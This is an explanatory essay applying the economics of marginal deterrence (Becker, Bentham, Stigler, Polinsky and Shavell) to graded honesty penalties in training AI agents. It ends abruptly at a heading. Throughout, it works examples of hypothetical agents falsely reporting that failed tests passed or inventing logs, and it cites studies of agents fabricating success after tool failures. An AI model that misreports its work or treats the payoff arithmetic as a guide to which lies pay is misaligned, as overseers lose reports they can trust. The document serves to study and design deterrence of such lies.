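# Marginal Deterrence and Graded Penalties for Small and Large Deceptions

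## Penalties, detection and the choice between a small and a large lie

In the economics of law enforcement, marginal deterrence is the principle that more serious offences should carry heavier expected penalties, so that people who are going to offend anyway have a reason to stop at a lesser offence. Writers on criminal law proposed the idea in the eighteenth century, and economists took it up again around 1970. It applies to any system of penalties in which a person can choose between a small wrong and a large one, including penalties for lying. Like legislators, developers who subtract points from a language model's score for dishonest answers must decide whether to penalize every falsehood equally.

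Suppose an AI agent, a language model that runs tools and carries out tasks with little supervision, has to repair a program and report the outcome. The repair fails, and only 12 of the program's 40 tests pass. The agent earns nothing if it admits this. A grader who believes its report gives it 4 points if it writes that most of the tests pass and 10 points if it writes that all 40 pass. The grader catches half of all false reports and deducts 12 points for each, without taking back the points first awarded. The expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty that follows, is therefore 6 points for either lie. Compared with honesty, the agent does 2 points worse on average by exaggerating and 4 points better by inventing a complete success, so the penalty deters the smaller lie but leaves the larger one as the most rewarding report.

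The numbers are invented, but agents do misreport failed work. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the answers claimed a success that nothing in the record supported. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents built to declare when they have finished made such claims in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a test suite of tasks in personal apps. Both papers classify a claim of success only as warranted or unwarranted, so they don't show how often an agent would have made the smaller overstatement instead.

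### Becker's offender

The arithmetic in the example follows the economist Gary Becker. In 1968 Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, set aside theories of criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He wrote that expected utility as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence (money plus whatever satisfaction comes with it), p the probability of conviction, f the money equivalent of the punishment and U the offender's utility function. A convicted offender keeps the gain and pays the punishment out of it; the others keep everything. For someone indifferent to risk the formula shrinks to Y − pf, and the offence pays whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Raising either p or f makes it less attractive, a symmetry that lies behind the well-known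 case for very high fines and rare detection.

Becker's model describes the decision whether to commit one given offence. Other offences enter it only through what he called a portmanteau variable, which also includes legal income and willingness to break the law. In a footnote, he adds that this variable depends on the penalties for competing offences and cites evidence that offenders switch between them. So he knew about this switching but left it out of his analysis.

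Suppose the grader's penalty drops from 12 points to 6. The expected penalty is now 3, and both lies beat honesty, the exaggeration by 1 point and the invention by 7. Becker's yes-or-no condition correctly predicts a lie, but not which one. That choice depends on the 6-point difference between their payoffs, which an equal penalty for both does not narrow.

### The principle from Montesquieu to Stigler

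In 1748, Montesquieu complained that French law gave the same punishment to highway robbers whether or not they killed their victims. He claimed that robbers in China did not kill because only those who murdered were cut to pieces, while robbers in Russia always killed because the punishment was the same either way. He gave no figures, and the Russian robbers had a second motive, since killing a potential witness lowered their chance of being punished. For countries with equal penalties, he suggested giving the lesser offender more hope of a pardon, which would lower the expected penalty for robbery alone without changing the sentence. He thought English highwaymen spared their victims because robbers who did not kill could hope for transportation to the colonies.

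In the next generation Beccaria generalized the point in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. If two crimes injure society unequally and the law punishes them equally, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever the greater brings more advantage. Later in the book he wrote that very harsh punishments also lead to serious crime in another way, because people commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first. An agent that invents a log file to support an invented test result would be doing the same thing.

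The idea appeared in a proverb well before philosophers wrote about it. BookBrowse's *One might as well be hanged for a sheep* traces the wording "As good be hang'd for an old sheep as a young lamb" to John Ray's *A collection of English proverbs*, published in 1678. For Oxfordshire between 1778 and 1836, the Bodleian's *Executions in Oxford* (2016) counts 14 executions for stealing a horse or a sheep and 5 for murder. These counts show that the law could hang both kinds of offender, but not which ran the greater risk, because they don't include how many thefts and murders were committed.

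In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Jeremy Bentham called his predecessors' maxim of proportion "more oracular than instructive", because nobody had explained what the proportion consisted in. He set out his own rules in the chapter *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences* (1789). The first requires the punishment to outweigh the profit of the offence, which is Becker's condition in words, and a later one requires a heavier punishment where punishment is less certain. The third rule concerns a person choosing between two offences, and requires the punishment for the greater to be heavy enough to make the lesser preferable. The fourth is stricter and requires some punishment for each separate part of the harm. Bentham reasoned that if a man receives the same punishment for ten blows as for five, the last five go unpunished, and anyone willing to strike five will go on to ten. By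 the same reasoning, if the penalty for lying is fixed, an agent already willing to report 30 passing tests instead of 12 can claim the remaining ten with no added penalty.

Bentham argued that graded penalties can still fail to deter if each penalty is fixed while the profit from the offence is indefinite. Under some Anglo-Saxon laws, his example, a killer paid 200 shillings for a peasant, six times as much for a nobleman and thirty-six times as much for the king. An heir could therefore kill the king and pay the 7,200 shillings out of the inheritance. Bentham also warned against grading penalties too finely, because people do not keep many minute distinctions in mind, and a distinction too complex for the people it is meant to guide is worse than useless.

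The modern name came from the economist George Stigler in 1970. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reprint of that article, observed that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars had just as well take five thousand. A footnote turns the remark against Becker's formula. Hold p and f fixed and ask how expected utility changes as the gain grows; the answer is

p·U′(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U′(Y)

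which is positive at every value of Y as long as more money is better than less. With fixed detection and a fixed fine, the larger crime is always the better one. Stigler added that of course both would rise with the gain to prevent this, and he made it a property of rational enforcement that expected penalties keep pace with expected gains, so that enlarging the offence brings no net profit.

Law and economics still uses his term, marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use it for deterring a more harmful act by giving it a higher expected sanction than a less harmful one. The deterrent is the difference between the two expected penalties. In the agent's case both are 6 points, and the difference would have to exceed 6 points before the invented success stopped being the better lie. Polinsky and Shavell's main caveat is that, to create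 a large enough difference, the authorities may have to set the penalty for the lesser act so low that more people commit it.

### Kinds of penalty and sizes of lie

A flat penalty is the same for every detected falsehood, whatever its size. A graded penalty rises with the size of the falsehood. A proportional penalty is a graded penalty under which a lie twice as large receives twice the penalty. Every schedule is limited by a penalty cap, the largest penalty that can be imposed. For a fine, the cap is the offender's wealth, and in training it is the limit developers place on the deduction.

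A flat penalty can still produce different expected penalties if some offences are detected more often than others. Under general enforcement, one effort detects all offences at the same rate, as when a police officer parked at the roadside notices litterers and speeding drivers alike. Specific enforcement directs effort at one kind of offence. A grader who rechecks a random half of all reports is enforcing generally. If the grader instead reruns the tests behind every perfect score and catches nine in ten of the invented ones, the flat penalty of 12 points becomes an expected penalty of 10.8 for inventing a perfect score, which is more than the 10 points gained by doing so.

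Shading is a small falsehood with a small payoff, such as rounding a result up, and a bold lie is a large falsehood with a large payoff, such as inventing the result. For lies between these extremes, "size" is ambiguous because it can mean what the lie earns, how far it departs from the truth, how implausible it is, or how much harm it does.

Two reports show how widely a lie's distance from the truth, believability, payoff and harm can diverge. An agent tests an infusion pump's software and finds that 99 of 100 checks pass. The check that prevents an overdose fails, but the agent reports that all 100 passed. The figure is only one check away from the truth and entirely believable, yet it gets the software released and could kill a patient. A second agent, asked for a short reading list, adds that it compared all 400 entries with the original publications, when it opened none of them. That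 claim is far from the truth and hard to believe, but it gains the agent almost nothing because nobody asked for the comparison, and it hurts no one because the entries happen to be correct. A schedule graded by distance from the truth would punish the first agent lightly and the second heavily, while one graded by payoff or harm would do the reverse. The first report is neither shading nor a bold lie, because it is close to the truth but has a large payoff.

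Bentham noticed part of this in theft, where profit and mischief usually go together but a thief may also take things of no use to him. Plausibility has its own effect on lying in experiments. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel had participants draw a number at random and paid them according to the number they reported. More of them told a partial lie when the highest number was less likely to come up.

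### How training turns a penalty into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader or a program gives each one a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces its possible outputs. An honesty penalty is an amount developers subtract from the reward when a judge finds the output false or deceptive. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same task and compares each score with the group's average. In the agent's case, an invented success scores 10 when the grader misses it and −2 when the grader catches it, which averages 4 over many attempts. The exaggeration averages −2 and the admission scores 0. If the policy starts out producing all three equally often, the overall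 average is two thirds of a point. Only the invented success scores above that on average, so training makes it more frequent and makes both the exaggeration and the honest admission rarer. The model doesn't need to know the penalty or calculate anything, because repeated sampling replaces the offender's calculation. Unlike in Becker's account, a lie that the policy never produces receives no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would have been.

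### Lies and factual errors

We have assumed so far that the agent is lying, meaning that it represents the truth internally but reports something else. A false report can also be a factual error, in which case it matches what the agent represents. A grader who only compares the report with the facts cannot tell a lie from an error.

Much of what researchers label fabrication is probably error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, broke the tools of four agents in controlled ways over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned data that looked sound but was incomplete. One agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as total revenue, when the true figure was 48,750. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned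 incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once, which suggests that it took the data as valid. The permission errors are harder to excuse as mistakes, because the tool refused access outright and 15.3% of the runs still ended in fabrication.

Whether an agent reports a failure honestly seems to depend heavily on whether it has any sign of the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted values they did not have, or invented reasons for withholding them, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled a failure, and agents that received the signal reported it honestly. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the failure was always in plain view. For the three models they tested first, the rate of unsupported claims of success was close to zero under neutral prompts.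 It reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers, and such claims were common when the prompt asked the model to conceal the failure. These false reports are closer to lying because the model's input contained the contrary evidence, though that does not prove that the model represented the truth when it answered.

This difference matters for the design of penalties, because a steeper penalty for the larger falsehood can only influence an agent that is choosing between a small lie and a large one. The agent that added up half the rows was not making that choice, though a penalty might still teach it to reread the file or to hedge. Mistakes by the grader matter too. Stigler warned that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because it shrinks the difference in expected punishment between offending and not offending. If the grader in the opening example wrongly marked one in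 four honest admissions as false, an honest report would lose an expected 3 points, and the exaggeration, which loses 2, would become the better report.

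## Which lie pays under flat, proportional and steeper penalties

Let s be the size of a lie, measured here by its payoff unless the text says otherwise. The lie earns a gain g(s), the grader catches it with probability p(s), and a caught liar pays a penalty F(s) but keeps the gain. On average the lie is worth

U(s) = g(s) − p(s)F(s)

and the truth is worth 0, on the assumption that the grader never penalizes an honest report. A liar interested only in the payoff tells the lie with the highest U, or the truth if every U is negative. This is Becker's formula for someone indifferent to risk, except that the gain, the chance of detection and the penalty can now all vary with the size of the offence.

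Under a flat penalty F and a constant detection rate p, the value of a lie is g(s) − pF. The penalty deters every lie that gains less than pF and no lie that gains more. In a comparison between two lies it drops out:

U(s₂) − U(s₁) = [g(s₂) − pF] − [g(s₁) − pF] = g(s₂) − g(s₁)

Doubling the flat penalty F makes every lie worse by the same amount, so the lie with the largest gain remains the best choice until F is high enough to make the truth better than any lie. Risk aversion doesn't change this ranking, because Stigler's footnote on Becker's formula holds for anyone who prefers more money to less.

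Now suppose the penalty and the gain are both proportional to the lie's size, at f and b points per unit. The value of a lie becomes (b − pf)s, which has the same sign at every size. No lie is worth telling if pf is larger than b, but if pf is smaller, every lie is worth telling and the largest has the highest value. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a polluter whose waste does 100 dollars of harm per gallon and whose expected fine rises from 100 dollars for one gallon to 500 for five. They regard this as the correct incentive because each further gallon raises the expected fine by as much as the harm it does. By the formula, a polluter who saves 80 dollars a gallon by dumping will dump nothing, and one who saves 120 will dump all their waste.

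For the smaller of two lies to be the better one, the expected penalty has to rise by more than the gain:

p(s₂)F(s₂) − p(s₁)F(s₁) > g(s₂) − g(s₁)

A penalty that rises with the size of a lie may still fail to deter larger lies, because the extra expected penalty can be smaller than the extra gain. When size varies continuously, the liar stops enlarging the lie where the two are equal. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, write this stopping point as t·b′(a) = μ·f′(a), where a is the severity of the act, b the benefit from it, t the strength of the individual's motive, μ the detection rate and f the sanction. Under a flat sanction, f′(a) is zero while the left side stays positive, so the offender has no reason to stop short of the most severe act available.

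If the condition holds at every step, including the first step from the truth to the smallest lie, no lie benefits the liar and everyone is honest. The choice between a small lie and a large one matters in practice when the enforcer can't impose penalties heavy enough to deter every lie.

### Two lies under a penalty cap

Suppose that shading gains 2 points and a bold lie gains 6. The grader catches half of each, and the developers can deduct at most 11 points. The table gives the average value of each lie under five schedules, the last of which exceeds that limit.

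| Schedule | Penalty for shading | Penalty for the bold lie | Value of shading | Value of the bold lie | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | +2 | +6 | Bold lie |
| Flat, at the cap | 11 | 11 | −3.5 | +0.5 | Bold lie |
| Proportional, up to the cap | 3.67 | 11 | +0.17 | +0.5 | Bold lie |
| Steeper than proportional | 2 | 11 | +1 | +0.5 | Shading |
| Flat, above the cap | 13 | 13 | −4.5 | −0.5 | Truth |

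The flat penalty of 11 takes an average of 5.5 points from a liar. This deters shading, which gains only 2 points, but falls half a point short of the 6 points gained by the bold lie. The proportional schedule takes back an average of eleven twelfths of any gain, so the bold lie still leaves the liar with more than shading does. Only the steeper schedule meets the condition, because its expected penalties of 1 and 5.5 points differ by 4.5, while the gains differ by 4.

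Such a schedule has to fit within a narrow range. With half of all lies caught, the penalty for the bold lie has to exceed the penalty for shading by more than 8 points, so under a cap of 11 the penalty for shading has to stay below 3. But deterring shading takes a penalty above 4, so no single penalty for shading can both steer the liar away from the bold lie and make shading unprofitable. The same holds for other numbers. Whenever the cap is too low to deter the bold lie, penalties have to rise more than in proportion to the gains to make shading the better choice, because a proportional schedule leaves the liar the same fraction of every gain, and the lie with the largest gain still pays most.

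The flat penalty fails in this example because deterring the bold lie takes more than 12 points (the gain of 6 divided by the detection rate of 0.5) and the cap is 11. Without the cap, a flat penalty of 13 would deter both lies, and so would a proportional schedule of 4.33 and 13. With the cap, a flat penalty of 11 would still make the truth the best report if the grader caught more than six lies in eleven, or about 55%.

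Stigler remarked that doubling or halving a well-made schedule distorts it. Halving the steeper schedule gives penalties of 1 and 5.5, under which shading is worth 1.5 points and the bold lie 3.25. Doubling it raises the penalty for shading to 4, but the cap keeps the penalty for the bold lie at 11. Shading is then worth nothing and the bold lie half a point. Either change makes an agent switch from shading to the bold lie, even though doubling makes the schedule harsher.

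Weaker detection causes a similar problem. Crinò and colleagues describe three crimes, the worst of which already carries the maximum punishment. When the detection rate falls, some people who would have committed the middle crime commit the worst one instead. The authorities can't punish the worst crime more heavily, so they can only prevent this shift by reducing the penalty for the middle one. In the two-lie example, if the grader catches 40% of lies instead of half, shading under the steeper schedule is worth 1.2 points and the bold lie 1.6. To make shading the more rewarding lie again, the developers would have to cut its penalty from 2 points to less than 1. If the grader catches fewer than four lies in eleven, even unpunished shading is worth less than the bold lie.

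### What leniency towards shading costs

Some agents have no chance to tell the bold lie. For example, an agent may have a real test result that it could round up but no missing result to invent. Under the flat penalty of 11, this agent would lose 3.5 points by shading, so it reports honestly. Under the steeper schedule it gains a point by shading, so it lies.

In a group of 100 agents, 30 can tell either a bold lie or a small one, and 70 can tell only a small one. Under the flat penalty, the 30 tell bold lies and the 70 report honestly, while under the steeper schedule all 100 tell small lies. Which outcome is better depends on how much harm each kind of lie does, a comparison studied in the theory of optimal penalties. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, even conclude that a range of very minor acts should be legal.

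The proportional schedule produces the worst outcome of the three. Its penalty of 3.67 for shading is too high to draw the 30 agents away from the bold lie and too low to keep the other 70 honest, so 30 agents tell bold lies and 70 tell small ones. Any shading penalty between 3 and 4 points has the same result. In this case, developers who choose a proportional penalty as a compromise between the flat and steep schedules would get the disadvantages of both.

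Leniency also matters when an agent can lie more than once. Three separate shadings gain 6 points, as much as one bold lie. If the grader checks and penalizes each shading separately, the three are worth 3 points in total under the steeper schedule, compared with half a point for the bold lie. Under the flat penalty the three shadings lose 10.5 points, because the agent risks the full penalty three times for the same total gain. The grader has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one. Stigler made this point about thieves. With detection probability p, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which he thought gave criminals a strong incentive to attempt rare thefts of very large sums.

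A flat penalty favours putting a deception into one statement, while a steep schedule favours spreading it over several. A proportional penalty is neutral, since three penalties of 3.67 add up to one of 11. Developers who want a steep schedule without rewarding a string of small lies could grade the report as a whole, so that three shadings that gain 6 points in total receive the penalty for a 6-point lie.

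### Selection and switching

A flat penalty can raise the average size of the remaining lies through selection, by deterring small lies without leading anyone to tell a larger one. Suppose each of 100 agents has only one possible lie, which gains 2 points for 60 of them and 6 points for the other 40. With no penalty, all of them lie and the average gain is 3.6 points. A flat penalty of 11 deters the 60 agents with small lies but not the other 40, so the average gain per lie rises to 6 points.

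Agents can switch lies only if both are available to them. When each of the 100 agents can tell either lie, all of them shade under the steeper schedule of 2 and 11. Raising the penalty for shading to 11 makes the schedule flat, and all 100 then tell the bold lie. The average gain again rises to 6 points, but this time because the same agents are telling larger lies.

The two cases differ in the number of bold lies, which stays at 40 in the first and rises from none to 100 in the second, but not in the average size of a lie. Real populations probably contain agents of both kinds, so records that follow the same agent from one schedule to the other would distinguish the cases more directly.

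Adding a flat penalty can't make agents switch from shading to the bold lie in this model. The bold lie is worth 4 points more than shading with or without the penalty, so an agent with both options was already telling the bold lie. A flat penalty pushes liars towards bigger lies only in comparison with a graded schedule that would have held them at smaller ones. The switch can also be abrupt: if the developers raise the penalty for shading from 2 points to 2.9, no agent changes its choice, but at 3.1 every agent with both options moves to the bold lie. The change would be more gradual if gains varied among agents.

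### Lies with an inner cost

In the examples so far, a liar has had nothing to lose except the penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who knows the truth, wants a receiver to believe something better, and bears a cost that increases with the distance between the claim and the truth. Each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. Kartik mentions three origins for such a cost: random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a plain aversion to lying. The first is the penalty already in the formula. The other two form an inner cost c(s), which the liar bears whether or not the grader catches the lie. With a flat penalty and constant detection,

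U(s) = g(s) − c(s) − pF

The best size is the one at which g(s) − c(s) is largest, and F has no influence on it.

The size of a lie is its distance from the truth, measured here as the number s of failed tests that an agent reports as passed. Suppose each false pass gains the agent one point, while its aversion to lying subtracts s²/20 points in total. The agent does best with ten false passes, because the tenth adds about as much to the subtraction as it gains. That lie is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. A flat expected penalty of 3 points reduces its value to 2, but ten is still the best number. If the expected penalty is 6 points, the agent reports honestly. No flat penalty makes a smaller or larger lie, such as five or fifteen false passes, the agent's best choice.

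A proportional penalty makes the lie smaller when the net gain levels off as the lie grows. If each false pass adds half a point to the expected penalty, the best number of false passes falls from ten to five. The earlier result, that a proportional penalty deters lies of every size or none, depended on a gain that grows linearly with the size of the lie.

The case against flat penalties is weaker when a liar is more reluctant to tell the bigger lie. In the two-lie example, if reluctance takes half a point off the gain from shading and 5 points off the gain from the bold lie, the net gains are 1.5 and 1. The liar then shades even when there is no penalty, and any flat penalty above 3 points makes it honest. No flat penalty deters shading while leaving the bold lie worthwhile. People seem to differ in how much the size of a lie bothers them. In the experiment in *Lying Aversion and the Size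 of the Lie*, the highest number was the most common false report, but some participants who lied claimed less than they could have. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent of this reluctance may be effort, if inventing a complete set of logs takes more steps than rounding up a figure.

The penalty can also depend on what the audience comes to believe. In Eilat and Neeman's *Communication with Endogenous Deception Costs* (2021), it increases with the distance between the beliefs a message produces and the beliefs the audience should have held. An outlandish claim that nobody believes would then carry a small penalty, whereas in Kartik's model the penalty would be large.

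The truth can be worth less than 0 when the receiver expects exaggeration, as in Kartik's model. The receiver marks claims down, so a sender who tells the truth appears worse than they are. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, although the receiver is not systematically fooled. Suppose this discounting lowers an honest agent's payoff by 1 point while the gains from lying stay at 2 and 6. The flat penalty of 13 made the truth the best report in the table, but it no longer does, because the truth now loses 1 point and the bold lie loses only half a point.

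### When detection depends on size

If the penalty stays at 11 points for both lies, but the grader catches only one shading in ten and still catches half of the bold lies, the expected penalties are 1.1 and 5.5 points. These are almost the same as under the steeper schedule with equal detection. Shading nets 0.9 points and the bold lie nets 0.5, so the liar chooses shading.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that enforcers can create marginal deterrence by making more harmful acts likelier to be detected. For example, police can put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than into catching those who don't. They add that enforcers can't do this under general enforcement. Shavell's argument for sanctions that rise more steeply with harm, in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989), also depends on the acts being equally likely to be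 detected.

Increasing detection of the bold lie works better still, as long as shading doesn't go unchecked. If the grader catches half of the shadings and 60% of the bold lies, the flat penalty of 11 makes shading worth −3.5 points and the bold lie −0.6. The agent that could only shade also stays honest, which the steeper schedule couldn't achieve. Deciding which reports to check is difficult because, before checking, a grader can see how large a claim is but not how large a lie it is. Extra checks on perfect scores will also fall on agents that earned them. Those checks take time, but they aren't unfair if they are accurate.

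Large lies can also be harder to catch. An agent that rounds up a figure leaves the true figure in its logs, while one that invents an entire experiment may leave nothing to compare the claim with. Montesquieu's Russian robbers, who killed possible witnesses, improved their chances in a similar way. Suppose that the grader still catches half of the shadings but only 30% of the bold lies. At the maximum penalty of 11, the bold lie is now worth 2.7 points, which is more than shading would be worth if it went unpunished. The penalty for the bold lie would have to exceed 13.3 points to make unpunished shading the better lie, and 20 points to deter the bold lie altogether. Both figures are above the cap, so the developers would have to improve detection or reduce what the bold lie gains.

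### Losing the gain on detection

Unlike Becker, Stigler counted the gain only when the crime succeeds, and his condition for marginal deterrence compares the growth of that expected gain with the growth of the expected punishment. If detection costs the liar the gain as well as the penalty, the value of a lie becomes

U(s) = (1 − p(s))g(s) − p(s)F(s)

When caught liars lose their gain and half of all lies are caught, the expected gain falls from 2 points to 1 for shading and from 6 to 3 for the bold lie. A flat penalty of 11, which is within the cap, then makes shading worth −4.5 and the bold lie −2.5, so both are worth less than telling the truth. Losing the gain acts as a proportional penalty, equal to the gain itself, on top of the flat one. Any flat penalty above 6 points now deters both lies, whereas before it had to be above 12.

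The flat part still lowers the value of both lies by the same amount. If the penalty is only 5 points, shading is worth −1.5 and the bold lie +0.5, so the liar again tells the bold lie. However, the gap in value between them has narrowed from 4 points to 2. A graded schedule would now need penalties that differ by more than 4 points instead of 8, which allows a heavier penalty on shading.

In training, a bold lie's average score depends on how developers combine the penalty with the reward. If they subtract 11 points from the 6 that the lie earned, a caught lie scores −5, and averaging that with the 6 points for an uncaught lie gives half a point. If they discard the 6 points and assign −11 instead, the average is −2.5. Discarding the reward helps only if the cap applies to the penalty alone. If the cap limits the total loss on detection to 11 points, forfeiting the 6 points leaves 5 for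 the penalty, and the average is half a point again.

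## When the best penalties are graded and when they are uniform

In the mixed group of 100 agents, the flat penalty leads to 30 bold lies and the steeper schedule leads to 100 cases of shading. If shading does 1 unit of harm and a bold lie does 3, the flat penalty leaves 90 units of harm and the steeper schedule leaves 100. If a bold lie does 5 units, the flat penalty leaves 150 and the steeper schedule still leaves 100. The steeper schedule leaves less harm whenever a bold lie does more than three and a third times the harm of shading.

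This comparison assumes the amount of checking is fixed. In the economic theory of enforcement, the enforcer also chooses how much to check, which creates a strong argument for punishing every offence as heavily as possible.

### The argument for maximal penalties

Catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of being caught, p, multiplied by the fine, f. An enforcer who halves p and doubles f therefore deters as many people for less money. Becker concluded that, with such offenders, society loses least when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is high enough to make up for it. He thought this explained why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

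Suppose agents produce 1,000 reports. If the developers check half of them and deduct 13 points for each falsehood, the expected penalty is 6.5 points, which deters even the bold lie that gains 6. If they check one report in twenty and deduct 130 points, the expected penalty is the same, but they make 50 checks instead of 500.

Such a penalty may never have to be imposed. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, describes a conundrum in the literature after Becker. If the expected sanction deters all crime, nobody is punished, so even an expensive sanction costs society nothing. Grading then has no purpose. A lighter penalty for shading would spare no one, and the developers would have to measure the size of each lie rather than just establish that a report is false.

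When penalties are capped, the best policy still leaves some people undeterred. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is the cap, because an enforcer with a lower fine could raise it and spend less on detection. They also find that the enforcer should stop short of full deterrence. The last offenders to be deterred gain about as much as the harm they do, so deterring them achieves almost nothing and still costs money. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extends the point to acts that society would like to eliminate, such as tax evasion, since deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth.

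### Separate checks for separate lies

Uniform penalties can still be best when people choose between offences, provided that the enforcer can look for each offence separately. Shavell found that the optimal sanctions for different acts are then equal, because Becker's argument for replacing some detection with harsher penalties applies to each act separately.

If both lies carry the maximum penalty of 11 points, the developers can deter shading, which gains 2 points, by checking 19% of modest claims, and the bold lie, which gains 6, by checking 55% of perfect scores. The expected penalties are then 2.09 and 6.05 points. If 800 of the 1,000 reports make modest claims and 200 report perfect scores, this takes 262 checks, compared with 550 if the developers check everything at the higher rate. If they cut the penalty for shading to 4.2 points, they would have to check half of the modest claims,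 instead of 19%, to deter it equally well.

An enforcer can vary the monitoring and keep the maximal penalty for every act without knowing in advance who committed which offence. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, credit Mookherjee and Png (1992) with the observation that a signal correlated with the offence is enough. The size of a claim is one such signal.

### One check for every lie

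By contrast, Shavell (1991), in *Specific versus General Enforcement of Law*, finds that under general enforcement, which catches many kinds of offence at once, the best sanctions are low for slightly harmful acts, rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the worst acts.

The penalty for the worst acts is already at the cap, so the enforcer has to keep the detection rate p fairly high to deter them. The same enforcement detects minor offences at that rate too, at no extra cost. Raising the penalty for minor offences no longer saves money, because the enforcer can't reduce their detection without also weakening deterrence of the worst acts. The enforcer can therefore set the penalty f for a minor act so that the expected penalty equals the harm h. Polinsky and Shavell write this as f = h/p up to the cap. With half of all offences detected and a cap of 11, the best fine is 2 for an act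 that does 1 unit of harm, 6 for one that does 3 units, and 11 for any that does 5.5 or more.

Each person in this model has only one possible offence, so marginal deterrence is not the reason for grading penalties. A fine above h/p is too high because it deters acts that benefit the offender more than they harm others. This reasoning is hard to apply to lying, because when a model earns reward for a false report, nobody receives a benefit that could offset the harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society disregards offenders' gains, it will want more deterrence, possibly complete. If no lie is worth allowing, then no penalty for shading the truth is too heavy, as long as it falls only on lies.

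A grader may confuse shading the truth with acceptable simplification. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when authorities sometimes misjudge compliance, people often take more care than is worthwhile to avoid being found in violation. A model that faces heavy penalties for small inaccuracies might likewise fill its reports with qualifications or omit rough estimates that readers would want.

A grader that reads a whole transcript for any false statement resembles Polinsky and Shavell's tax auditor, who may find several kinds of infraction in one return. The grader is still enforcing generally even if it notices 80% of invented results and 30% of rounded ones, as long as the only way to catch more of either is to read more carefully, which catches more of both.

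### Choosing between offences under general enforcement

Shavell finds that sanctions may have to rise more steeply with harm when people can choose between offences and the enforcer can't look for each one separately. Polinsky and Shavell explain why with two acts. The best fine for the lesser act is its harm divided by the probability of detection (h/p) if each person can commit only one of the acts, but it is lower if each person can commit either.

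Suppose that shading does 2 units of harm and a bold lie does 8, measured in the same units as the gains. The grader catches half of each and fines the bold lie the maximum of 11. The fine for shading starts at 4, which makes its expected penalty equal to its harm. Cutting that fine to 3.6 lowers the expected penalty to 1.8 and changes the behaviour of two groups:

- Some honest people start to shade. They gain between 1.8 and 2 units and do 2 units of harm, so each of them causes a net loss of at most 0.2.
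- Some people who would have told the bold lie now shade. Each of them does 6 units less harm and gives up at most 3.7 units of gain, so society is better off by at least 2.3.

The first small cut therefore causes almost no net loss. Further cuts cause larger losses, because they attract people whose gain from shading is well below the harm it does.

This favourable calculation counts the liars' gains as benefits. If those gains are left out because they are worth nothing to anyone else, each honest person who starts shading adds 2 units of harm and each person who gives up the bold lie removes 6. Leniency then reduces total harm only if it draws more than one person away from the bold lie for every three honest people it leads to shade. The case for a lower penalty on shading is therefore weaker for honesty penalties than in the original model, and it depends on how many agents were going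 to tell the bold lie.

### Leaving the smallest offences unpunished

In Mookherjee and Png's model, people choose from many levels of an activity, such as how much to pollute. The enforcer monitors every level at the same rate but can prosecute and punish different levels at different rates. Under the best policy, as minor acts become more serious, the expected penalty rises by less than the harm, and the most minor acts carry no penalty.

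The cap may explain this. If the grader catches half of all lies and can deduct at most 11 points, the expected penalty for the worst lie is at most 5.5 points. Any expected penalty on a trivial lie narrows the gap between the two penalties. Suppose an agent can gain 5.6 points from a bold lie that does 8 units of harm, or 0.2 points from a trivial one that does 0.1. With the maximum deduction, the bold lie gains the agent 0.1 points on average, so the agent prefers the trivial lie if it goes unpunished. Deducting more than 0.2 points for the trivial lie would bring its average gain below 0.1 and make the bold lie the better choice.

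Each agent that switches from the bold lie to the trivial one reduces harm by 7.9 units. Leaving the trivial lie unpunished therefore reduces total harm even if 78 honest agents start telling it for every one that switches. However, this policy works only on agents for which the bold lie was barely worthwhile. An agent that could gain 6 points from the bold lie would still tell it.

For more harmful acts, Mookherjee and Png find that the expected penalty may rise faster or more slowly than harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Polinsky and Shavell give a simple case in which the cost of punishment raises the penalty. If imposing each fine costs the authorities k, the best fine is h/p + k, where h is the harm and p is the probability of detection, because the offender causes that cost as well as the harm.

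Even if the grader doesn't punish small falsehoods, developers could still correct or record them without changing the reward. The model leaves out the possibility that unpunished small lies lead to larger ones later, because each person in it makes a single choice.

### Exceptions to a rising scale

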